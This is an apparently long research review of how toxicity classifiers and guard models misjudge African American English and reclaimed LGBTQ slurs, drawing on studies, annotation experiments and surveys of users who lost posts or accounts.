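The experiment probably overstates the effect of the information alone. The instructions also stated that certain words, including the n-word, "are considered harmless in African American English", and included completed examples. Some workers may simply have followed this guidance or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge. About 75% of the workers were white, so the study shows that a mostly white group changed its ratings, but not how AAE speakers would have rated the tweets. AAE speakers' ratings would be a better standard for judging the labels.

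*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites later research by Sap and others in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A platform that hired such annotators could wrongly remove more posts by Black users while leaving up more abuse against them.

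### Five datasets, five classifiers

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) tested whether the problem was limited to one or two datasets. Besides the Davidson and Founta datasets, they used one by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, another by Waseem alone, and one by Jennifer Golbeck and others. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset, then compared each classifier's predictions for 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in language associated with Black Americans and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English.

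| Training dataset | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

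Only one result went in the other direction: the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy dataset labeled 0.3% of white-aligned tweets as racist, compared with 0.1% of black-aligned ones. Davidson and Weber had helped build the dataset that produced the largest gaps, so it is hard to suspect them of choosing an easy target.

The gap persisted when different groups of people labelled the tweets. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled Waseem's own dataset, yet the classifier trained on their labels flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones. Of the workers who labelled the Founta dataset, 48% were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues questioned whether all of them understood English well enough for the task.

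For these two 2019 studies, researchers trained their own classifiers on public datasets, and the only commercial product either team examined was Perspective. Neither study tested Twitter's system, although writers sometimes cite them as evidence that Twitter's moderation was biased. Twitter did not disclose how it identified hate speech, so outsiders could not tell whether its software made the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues concluded that anyone who used the datasets to take action against users would probably penalise African Americans more than white people.

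### Could the tweets really be more offensive?

Both studies compare how often a classifier flags each group's tweets. A difference is evidence of bias only if the groups' tweets are about equally offensive. Sap and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote and say that testing it would take a deep understanding of each community's norms. Davidson and colleagues list it among their limitations.

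It is possible to work out how wrong the assumption would have to be. Suppose a classifier treats both groups alike, catching the same share of abusive tweets (*c*) and wrongly flagging the same share of acceptable ones (*f*). If *a* and *b* are the shares of each group's tweets that are truly abusive, then:

gap between the groups' flag rates = (*a* − *b*) × (*c* − *f*)

Since *c* − *f* cannot be more than 1, the real difference in abuse must be at least as large as the gap in flags. The Founta classifier flagged 17.8% of black-aligned tweets as abusive and 8.0% of white-aligned ones. Without bias, abuse would have to be at least 9.8 percentage points more common in the black-aligned tweets to explain the whole gap. Founta's team estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. One group's rate could be above the average, but a difference of nearly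 ten points is implausible.

It becomes more plausible if "abusive" includes ordinary swearing. Someone who thinks a filter should remove all profanity could accept a large part of the gap as correct enforcement. The burden on AAE speakers would then come from the rule itself, as it did with Meta's ban on female nipples. A site that wants to remove only abuse cannot justify the gap this way, since many people swear in AAE for emphasis or out of affection.

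Certain swear words could also inflate the correlations between AAE and toxicity labels, if the model that infers dialect treats them as signs of AAE and annotators mark them as offensive. Sap and colleagues checked for this by recalculating the correlations without the tweets that contained a given word, one word at a time. The correlations held except for the "hateful" label in the Founta dataset, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the n-word. The survey participants' tweets avoid this problem because the participants stated their own race, and a gap of about 1.5 to 1 remained.

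The way researchers collected the tweets adds to the problem. To find enough abuse, Davidson's team searched for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech words. Some of those terms are common in AAE, so the search brought in many AAE tweets, nearly all containing a word that annotators were likely to mark as offensive. Harmless AAE tweets without those words had little chance of being included. A classifier built from the results is trained on too few harmless examples of AAE, just as Jigsaw's early one was trained on too few harmless uses of "gay", so correcting the labels would solve only part of the problem.

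### Swearing, grammar and meaning

Davidson and colleagues tried to control for vocabulary by comparing only tweets that shared a word. Among tweets containing the n-word, the classifier trained on their own dataset labeled 58% of the black-aligned ones hate speech and 42% offensive, compared with 65% and 35% of the white-aligned ones. It gave more than 99% of the tweets in each group one of these two labels, so it was reacting to the word almost regardless of who used it. Since the word was 15 times as common in the black-aligned tweets, those users were affected most.

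Even so, the n-word and a common sexist insult, which the researchers tested in the same way, can account for at most about a quarter of the gap. The classifier's two labels together covered 22.2% of black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. The two words appeared in at most about 4% of black-aligned tweets and about 0.65% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 3.3 points.

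Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, studied swearing more broadly by replacing the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass". A classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled 96% of the original tweets offensive and 64% of the edited versions. With the Founta dataset, the share labelled hateful fell from 28% to 5.5%.

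Grammar seemed to matter much less. The team searched 50,000 AAE tweets for features such as "finna" (about to) and the habitual "be" in "he be working out" (he works out regularly). The classifier labeled about 28% of the tweets with these features offensive, the same share as in the whole collection. The study had no white-aligned tweets for comparison, so it can show what triggered the classifiers within AAE but not how much of the gap between dialects comes from swearing. The edits were also imperfect, since only 78% of the 50 checked had both lost all their swear words and kept their meaning.

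Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, counted expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech in tweets, YouTube film reviews and recorded interviews. In all three settings, texts with more of these expressions tended to get higher Perspective scores, even after statistical controls for swearing, grammar and other features. In the tweets, swearing had about four times as strong an effect as these expressions did, but it did not explain the whole difference.

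The team also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores, pooling the results of six toxicity and sentiment tools. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more of the dictionary's expressions in 77% of pairs and fewer in 12%. In the film reviews, it had more in 48% and fewer in 37%. A site that acted only on Perspective scores above 0.55 would have been less affected by the bias in the reviews, where most scores were low.

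The dictionary is a rough measure of dialect. White interviewees used its expressions about as often as Black interviewees did, roughly once per sentence, so it must include many phrases now common in everyone's English. The study is good evidence that Perspective reacted to the expressions, but weaker evidence about how it treated Black speakers.

### Correcting the labels

The gap persisted with a more powerful classifier. For *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues trained a large language model on the Founta dataset and tested it on 12,000 of the tweets whose authors had reported their race. It flagged 12.6% of tweets by Black authors and 7.2% of tweets by white authors, a ratio of 1.7.

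The researchers tried several ways to make a classifier less biased without changing any labels. Some discarded training tweets that were too easy to classify, on the theory that the classifier learns shortcuts from them. The most successful method reduced the false positive rate on AAE tweets from 16.8% to 13.7% but left the gap between Black and white authors almost unchanged.

The researchers then used GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite tweets in African American English (AAE) as white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the rewritten version as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic, or 12%. A classifier trained on the relabelled data had a false positive rate of 12.7% on AAE tweets, and it flagged 10.6% of tweets by Black authors and 6.9% of those by white authors.

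Relabelling removed about a third of the racial gap (from 5.4 percentage points to 3.7), more than any other method did. This supports the annotation experiment's conclusion that the labels are part of the cause, but a ratio of 1.5 remained. The test may have included only about 1,100 tweets by Black authors, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The researchers agreed with 84% of the new labels in a sample of 50. They warned against using the technique in real systems, partly because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE.

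Halevy and colleagues instead sent any flagged AAE tweet to a second classifier trained on a large amount of AAE. On four datasets combined, the ordinary system was 2.85 times as likely to label an AAE tweet toxic as one in standard English, and the two-step system was 2.78 times as likely. One reason for the small improvement is that the second classifier was trained on toxicity labels from the same annotators. When the researchers read the 17 AAE tweets that their system had supposedly misclassified, they thought the annotators were wrong about six.

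### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The gap persists in at least one open model that developers still use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert gave AAE text an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as standard English, and an "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high. Toxic-bert is an older type of classifier, so the result is weak evidence about the newest systems. Like Perspective's ratio for LGBT terms, these ratios don't show how many posts would cross a threshold.

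Sabadin and colleagues tested five newer systems, including two current guard models, on pairs of messages that used similar words for harmful and harmless purposes. Across eleven languages, the systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. The tests did not include AAE, and two of the three authors work for a company that sells safety software. Still, a guard model that relies on wording is likely to have trouble with a dialect in which the same word can be an insult or a sign of friendship. Sabadin and colleagues also point out that AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most training data, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the problem.

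Other recent studies did not measure toxicity, but they show that general language models handle AAE less well than standard English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score possible answers during a chatbot's training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less often for AAE texts, and often scored them lower than equivalents in standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models were more likely to continue a passage in standard English than in AAE, even when it had begun in AAE. Grammar was the strongest trigger, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody", whereas the older classifiers that Harris and colleagues tested reacted most to swear words. If companies build moderation tools on models like these, correcting the overreaction to swear words may not be enough to remove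 bias against AAE.

Toxicity classifiers may have contributed to language models' weakness with AAE. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found in 2021 that using Perspective to make a language model less toxic also made it worse at handling AAE. Developers also use such classifiers to filter training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that these filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAE, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections.

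## Reclaimed slurs, and whether language models read them better

A slur puts a person in a group and expresses contempt for that group. When members of the group reclaim the word, they replace the contempt with affection, pride or a shared joke. The spelling stays the same, so a filter that has learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse will tend to flag both uses.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of reclaiming. In "pride" reclamation, a group presents the word as an acceptable name for itself, as with "queer". In "insular" reclamation, the word expresses closeness within the group but remains unacceptable as a general name for it, as with the n-word. A filter that treated all reclaimed slurs alike would either block harmless uses of "queer" by outsiders or let outsiders use the n-word.

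### What a filter would need to know

To tell an attack from a friendly use, a filter would need several facts:

- whether the writer belongs to the group that the slur names;
- whom the word is aimed at, such as the writer, a friend or a stranger;
- what the people involved said earlier, and how well they know each other;
- whether the writer is using the word or only quoting or discussing it.

The text of a post sometimes shows whether a slur is being reclaimed. Someone who writes "some of us" after a slur is claiming to belong to the group, and quotation marks may show that the word is someone else's. In other posts, the same sentence could come from a friend or an enemy. Perspective API scores text without any information about the author or the conversation, so a given sentence gets the same score whoever wrote it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports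 that the API also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

Leiden University's *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020) explains that "bitch" can be a term of endearment among drag queens. Linguists use the term "mock impoliteness" for trading insults that both sides understand as friendly. LGBTQ people use it to build solidarity and to practise coping with real hostility.

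For *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score the toxicity of more than 114,000 tweets, including tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists. Many of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than the white nationalists' accounts. When the researchers read the tweets, they found that Perspective had failed to recognise that some usually offensive words mean something else in LGBTQ speech.

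Perspective ranked some drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists partly because Jigsaw's definition of toxicity is mainly about rudeness. A white nationalist can argue politely that some races are inferior, and a drag queen can swear at a friend. A tool that measured rudeness perfectly might still give the drag queen a higher score. The ranking is good evidence that a site should not use toxicity scores to find hate, but the scores for individual tweets are better evidence that Perspective misclassified drag queens' language.

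An account's overall score is also a poor guide to how many of its posts a filter would remove. Suppose one account posts 100 tweets that all score 0.3, while another posts 75 that score 0.05 and 25 that score 0.9. The first account has the higher average (0.30 against 0.26), but a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would remove none of its tweets and 25 of the second account's.

The study measured Perspective's scores, not removals. The researchers could collect the tweets because Twitter had left them up. Eduard Fosch Villaronga, a researcher at Leiden University, went too far when he said such tools mean drag queens "no longer have a voice on the internet". The test shows what could happen on a site that automatically deleted posts based on those scores.

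Classifiers also react to queer slang other than reclaimed slurs, so exempting a list of those slurs would not solve the problem. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two classifiers, including one that developers use to remove hateful text from language models' training data. Examples with reclaimed slurs received the highest toxicity scores, but some with drag slang such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) scored just as high. Much of this slang comes from Black and Latino communities, so the errors may overlap with the bias against African American English.

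### Slurs in posts by gender-queer authors

To say that a filter has misread a slur, researchers need someone to judge the correct reading. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues gave that job to six gender-queer annotators. The study uses "gender-queer" for people who are transgender or non-binary.

The researchers started with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles and picked those that seemed to use a slur harmlessly but that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, scored as highly toxic. They blanked out the slurs to make 109 templates and filled each one with eight different words in turn, including "queer" and "sissy". Two annotators rated each sentence twice, first assuming the writer belonged to the group the slur names, then assuming the writer did not.

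The annotators rated 15.5% of the sentences as harmful if an insider wrote them and 82.4% if an outsider did. Some of this gap comes from the instructions, which listed nine kinds of harm that counted only when an outsider was responsible, including using a slur pejoratively, and two that counted for anyone. The figures therefore don't measure how much authorship would have mattered to annotators who had to decide for themselves what was harmful.

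Dorn and colleagues then tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. When the author was assumed to be an insider, at most 40% of the sentences each system flagged were harmful. When the author was assumed to be an outsider, Perspective and Detoxify missed more than half of the harmful sentences. Because those two classifiers were too strict with insiders and too lenient with outsiders, changing the threshold for flagging would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

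In 464 of the sentences, both annotators thought the wording itself showed that the author was an insider. These should have been the easiest to judge, but the systems did worst on them. The study reports F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of harmful posts that a system finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

No system scored above 0.24 on F1, where 1 is perfect. That figure exaggerates the failure, because hardly any of the 464 sentences were harmful. The published recall figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that only about 15 were. With so few harmful sentences, even a modest number of false positives makes precision very low, which pulls down F1.

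The false positive rate, which can be estimated from the same results, is more informative. Given only the definition of harm, Llama 2 wrongly flagged roughly 45% of the harmless sentences. Telling it that an insider had written the post made almost no difference. When the researchers also gave it four worked examples with explanations, the rate fell to about 15%. A filter with that error rate is still poor, because it would remove about one in seven harmless posts from people who have made their identity clear.

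The language models also relied too much on which slur a sentence contained. With the simplest instructions, the slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with no more than 5% in the annotators' ratings. The models relied on it less as the researchers supplied more context.

### When the community disagrees

A natural remedy is to have people from the affected group label the training examples. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues tested whether these annotators agree with one another. They chose 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the "b-word" ("bitch") and the "f-word" (here an anti-gay slur). They recruited 21 annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, and each labelled posts containing a slur their own community had reclaimed.

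For each post, the annotators decided whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it targeted and in what context it appeared. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if the author was an insider, and if the author was an outsider.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

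α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and researchers usually regard 0.8 as high. If half of all answers are "yes" and half are "no", two answers picked at random will differ 50% of the time. If pairs of annotators actually differ 40% of the time, alpha is 1 − (0.4 ÷ 0.5) = 0.2.

Agreement across all the questions, measured by alpha, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. It was highest on whether a use was derogatory, where alpha was at most 0.33.

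Alpha can understate agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. If 95% of answers are "yes", two answers picked at random would differ only 9.5% of the time, so alpha can be near zero even when nine pairs of answers in ten match. Something like this may have happened when annotators considered the n-word used by an outsider, where alpha was −0.06. But it can't explain the disagreement about reclaiming, because even when the researchers merged pride and insular uses into one category, all the annotators agreed on only 11–13% of posts.

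Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post said certain women wanted "a lemonade moment". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, another thought it was nonsense, and they gave the post opposite labels. Several posts used the f-slur in its British sense of cigarettes, and at least one used the b-word for a dog.

Other disagreements would have remained even if the full conversation had been available. One interviewee said, "Different people are just going to have a different emotional response." A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging mainly to gay men who are not trans. Others had grown up hearing a slur only as an insult and first came across its friendly use at college or online.

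Pairs of annotators agreed much more often in the gender-queer study, reaching 0.80 for insiders' posts and 0.60 for outsiders' on a similar scale that also corrects for chance agreement. Dorn and colleagues had given their annotators a detailed definition of harm, whereas Chance and colleagues deliberately provided no training. Dorn's team also removed 88 sentences on which the two annotators gave opposite answers. If they did this before calculating agreement, it would have raised the score. Their sentences came from tweets chosen because the slur seemed harmless, while Chance's team included plainly hateful posts.

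Detailed instructions can therefore produce consistent labels, but whoever writes them decides much of what the community disagrees about. Without such instructions, a company that hires six annotators from a group will get labels that depend on which six it hires. A majority vote gives each post a single label but hides how close the vote was.

The annotators were a narrow group, all recruited through networks for people who work on AI. The researchers do not present them as representative. A broader sample might disagree even more, although people less interested in the subject might also hold simpler views.

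Chance and colleagues found a pattern in Perspective's scores when they compared its "identity attack" score for each post with the share of annotators who would report that post. The table shows the average gap between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Slur | Gap if the author is an insider | Gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

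Perspective's scores for the n-word were close to what Black annotators wanted for posts by outsiders, but far from what they wanted for posts by other Black people. No post containing the word scored below 0.40. The gaps are approximate, because a Perspective score of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of people would object. The contrast between the two columns for the n-word is more reliable, because both use the same posts and Perspective scores.

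### From Perspective to written policies

Perspective will go out of service after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw will not help customers move to another service.

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media used it. Hartmann and Tonneau's team found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter their training data.

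Perspective's closure will make the older findings harder to check. They were already difficult to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving each version a number that researchers could cite. When another team rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The drag queens' tweets might also have received different scores a few years later. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts to preserve some of the record. They add that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw disclosed so much about it, so the volume of criticism does not show that it was worse than its competitors.

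Many websites are likely to replace Google's Perspective API with language models. Discourse's *Google Perspective API*, a page for customers of the company's forum software, recommends general language models as more flexible and cheaper. Other sites may choose a guard model.

With an older classifier, a developer who wanted to protect reclaimed slurs had to collect new examples and retrain it. Some guard models let a website edit the written policy instead, for example by adding a sentence that permits reclaimed use. This gives the website more control, and more responsibility for the definition. It also depends on the model's ability to work out which uses the new sentence covers.

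### Eight systems and 300 posts

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested that assumption with the same 300 posts. They compared four systems built for moderation with four general language models, one of each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI. They used Perspective as a baseline.

The researchers took the annotators' majority vote as the correct answer. A post counted as "reclaimed" if most annotators had chosen either pride or insular reclamation, and as "derogatory" otherwise. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed.

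To compare each system with the majority vote, the study used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of labels:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Like alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would be right on 59% of the posts, but its kappa would be 0 because that is the agreement expected by chance.

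Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation were right more often than a system that always answered "reclaimed", and only after the researchers gave them definitions. Neither purpose-built nor general systems were consistently better.

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, along with nearly all the derogatory ones. A forum that deleted whatever WildGuard flagged would have banned the three words in practice.

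Meta's Llama Guard 3 policy prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. On a plain reading, it allows members of a group to use reclaimed slurs in a friendly way. But the model misapplied this reasonable rule, flagging reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, nearly always as hate.

All the systems did worst on the n-word. Kappa was negative for nearly all of them, and the best, Meta's general model Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. They did best on the b-word, which many people outside the group that reclaimed it also use.

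### What happened when the policy allowed reclaimed use

The researchers then explained reclaimed use in the instructions. They gave general models definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory", and added a sentence to the policy for Google's guard model, ShieldGemma, stating that reclaimed language was not a violation. The table shows whether each system's labels moved closer to the annotators' majority vote.

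| Developer | General model | Moderation system |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: closer | Omni-Moderation: closer |
| Google | Gemma 2: closer | ShieldGemma: closer |
| Meta | Llama 3.1: further away | Llama Guard 3: not tested with definitions |
| Allen Institute for AI | WildLlama: further away | WildGuard: not tested with definitions |

ShieldGemma improved the most with written policies, mostly because it flagged less. Its F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two falls were almost the same (0.15 and 0.13). For the b-word, the probability fell further for derogatory uses than for reclaimed ones.

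Flagging fewer posts raises F1 on this set because most of the posts use slurs in a reclaimed way. A system that labelled every post "reclaimed" would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of about 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's 0.64. Such a system would be equivalent to having no filter and would catch none of the attacks.

The extra sentence may still be worth adding if a site's main problem is that it removes too many friendly posts, because a more lenient filter will restore some of them. Raising the threshold could have a similar effect, but either change would let through more real abuse.

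The models' written explanations also suggest that the definitions did not help them distinguish reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. Before the researchers added the definitions, the explanations tended to describe features of a post, such as a "playful" or "affectionate" use of the b-word. Afterwards they mostly repeated words from the instructions, such as "pride" and "camaraderie". "Reclamatory", another word from the prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a post was *derogatory*. However, a model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

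Before receiving the definitions, the models rarely mentioned Black people when explaining a reclaimed use of the n-word, although they did mention LGBTQ people when explaining the f-word. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 began mentioning Black people once the instructions referred to members of the community.

### How far the results reach

The headline figures don't show how much the annotators disagreed about the n-word. When the six annotators judged whether a use was reclaimed, their agreement (alpha) was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word, where zero is the level expected by chance. The systems also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. A majority vote among people who agree no more than chance is a poor standard for scoring the systems, and even a careful human reader might not match it. The low kappa for the n-word may therefore reflect the annotators'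 disagreement as much as the systems' mistakes.

WildGuard flagged almost everything, and Perspective never gave a low score to a post containing the n-word. Neither result depends on which labels were treated as correct, so both are firmer evidence that the software reacted to the word itself.

The annotators and the systems were also given slightly different tasks. The annotators had to assume that the author was an insider. The general models' first set of instructions left this out, and the second added it along with the definitions, so some of the improvement may come from the information about the author rather than the definitions. A fairer test would have added the two separately, as Dorn and colleagues did.

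Chance and Chang had to reduce very different outputs to two labels. They counted a post as derogatory if WildGuard classified it as a harmful request, Llama Guard classified it as unsafe, or ShieldGemma gave it more than a 50% chance of breaking the hate speech policy. But a post can be unsafe for reasons unrelated to the slur. The results for Omni-Moderation are particularly hard to interpret, because Chance and Chang describe it as a service that returns scores but also report written answers from it.

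WildGuard's developers designed it mainly to check requests to chatbots and their replies, so a tweet is an unusual input for it. The researchers are concerned that websites increasingly reuse such systems for other purposes, though they do not claim that WildGuard fails at its intended job. The test is relevant to a website considering WildGuard as a replacement for Perspective.

With only 100 English posts for each slur, small differences between systems may be due to chance. Nearly half of the posts (141 of 300) came from DynaHate, a dataset that people created to train and challenge hate-speech detectors. Those posts may be harder to classify than ordinary conversation, and harder to imagine a friendly insider writing.

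The general models in the test date from 2024 or earlier, and three of the four are small, with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The best models of late 2026 are much more capable, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test of them, so it is unclear whether they share WildGuard's faults. They may well be better at recognising song lyrics, British slang and jokes. Greater ability would not reveal who wrote an ambiguous post, or settle a disagreement among the people the word refers to.

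However, websites may keep using smaller and older models long after better ones are available, because price and speed matter when a filter checks every post.

### Giving the filter more context

Since definitions alone helped so little, an obvious next step is to give the filter more information about each post's author. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) organised a competition, described in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, in which nineteen teams built systems to detect reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English posts. In one part, the systems received only the post, and in the other they also received the author's profile biography.

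One team used a language model to estimate, from a post and its author's biography, how likely the author was to be LGBTQ, then trained a second model on those estimates. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) reports that the full system did about as well in Italian and Spanish as an ordinary classifier without this step. The biographies may have contained too little information, or the classifier may already have picked up the same clues from the posts. Being LGBTQ is also an imperfect sign that an author is reclaiming a slur, because LGBTQ people sometimes use slurs to hurt one another.

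Even if software could accurately guess who is gay or transgender, it could expose people who have not come out, and a government or employer could misuse the results. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities for this reason, although their results show how much identity matters. Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to accept information about the speaker, the target and the conversation, but acknowledge that this means holding more personal data about people especially vulnerable to its misuse.

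Some useful context is less sensitive. Without labelling anyone's sexuality or race, a filter could use the earlier messages in a thread, or check whether two users regularly exchange friendly replies. It could also report that it lacks the information to decide, as Hartmann and colleagues recommend. Chance and Chang suggest sending such cases to human reviewers. That would help only if reviewers could see the context, which Meta's moderator could not in the case of the Argentine poem.

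Platforms can also let each user decide what to see. This helps when members of the same group disagree about a word, since one person can hide it without removing it for everyone. But if a filter for the n-word ignored context, a Black user couldn't use it to hide racist abuse without also hiding friends' messages that contain the word.

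## What users, platform records and lawsuits show about suppression

A biased score gets a post removed only if a platform acts on it. Audits like the one by Proebsting and colleagues can't show how many posts users lose, because a platform that buys a moderation service may choose a different threshold or have a person check each flag. Evidence of those losses has to come from users, the platforms' own records or the courts.

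### Why outsiders seldom know

A platform can't compare false positive rates across groups without knowing which users belong to each group. Many platforms don't record race, sexuality or gender identity, and people who are not out have good reason not to want this information recorded.

A platform can sometimes estimate how its moderation affects different groups. In 2019 Facebook's researchers examined a proposed system for automatically disabling Instagram accounts and found that Black users were 50% more likely than white users to lose their accounts. According to a report cited in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021), managers stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. The 50% figure, which outsiders could not have calculated, covers all disabled accounts,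 including any that had broken the rules, so it does not compare false positive rates.

The software's mistakes are also hard to separate from people's. Facebook said its systems acted before any user had reported the post in 97% of the 27 million hate-speech removals it attributed to AI in late 2020, according to Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021). Other removals begin with a user's report or a volunteer moderator's decision, and the person whose post is removed often can't tell whether software or a person initiated it. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) point out in *(In)visible moderation*, a study of marginalised users on Twitch and Reddit, that this makes bias difficult to assess.

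Users develop what Mayworm and colleagues call "folk theories" about why their posts disappear. These theories can be right. In 2017, creators correctly suspected that Restricted Mode was wrongly hiding LGBTQ videos. But someone who sees only their own removals can't know whether other people's posts are removed less often.

### A survey of 909 users

Haimson and colleagues asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had taken down their content or their account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". They recruited participants through Prolific, a company that pays people to answer surveys. Overall, 29% had lost content and 12% had lost an account. These figures do not describe Americans in general, because the researchers deliberately included many trans people, racial minorities and conservatives.

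| Participants | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Trans | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Black | No significant difference from white participants | 16% |
| White | – | 10% |
| Very conservative | 34% | 14% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Liberal | 30% | 13% |
| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |

The gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and the other characteristics they asked about. Trans participants had 3.2 times the odds of losing content and 4 times the odds of losing an account. Conservatives had 1.8 times moderates' odds of losing content and 2.9 times their odds of losing an account. Black participants had 2.5 times white participants' odds of losing an account.

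Being lesbian, gay, bisexual or queer made no significant difference to either result, although a sample of this size could miss a moderate effect. The survey therefore supports trans users' complaints better than a claim about LGBTQ users as a whole. The odds of losing an account also varied among trans people, because being non-binary was associated with about a third of the odds. By the same model, a non-binary trans person had only about 1.4 times the odds of a man who was not trans (4.01 × 0.35).

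Differences in how much people post could produce gaps like these without any bias. If a cisgender participant has a 26% chance of at least one disputed removal in a year, someone who posts twice as much, with the same risk per post, has a chance of about 45% (1 − 0.74²). That is close to the 46% of trans participants who reported one. The researchers did not adjust for how often people posted or which sites they used. The survey gives no evidence that trans participants posted twice as often, but some difference is plausible because, as the researchers note, trans people rely on online spaces for community.

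The question also counts any removal that the user disputed, whether or not the post broke a rule. One participant told the researchers that Facebook had banned him for 30 days after he wrote that he hated LGBT people. He disagreed with the decision, so his case counts the same as the removal of a harmless selfie.

### What the removed posts contained

To find out what sites had removed, Haimson and colleagues analysed a longer survey of 207 people who had experienced removals: 70 conservatives, 66 trans people and 100 Black people, with some overlap. They sorted the respondents' descriptions by subject and checked those with enough detail against the sites' rules.

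| What participants said they had lost | Conservative | Trans | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 24% | 23% | 21% |
| Clearly false information | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Content about Covid-19 | 19% | 6% | 2% |
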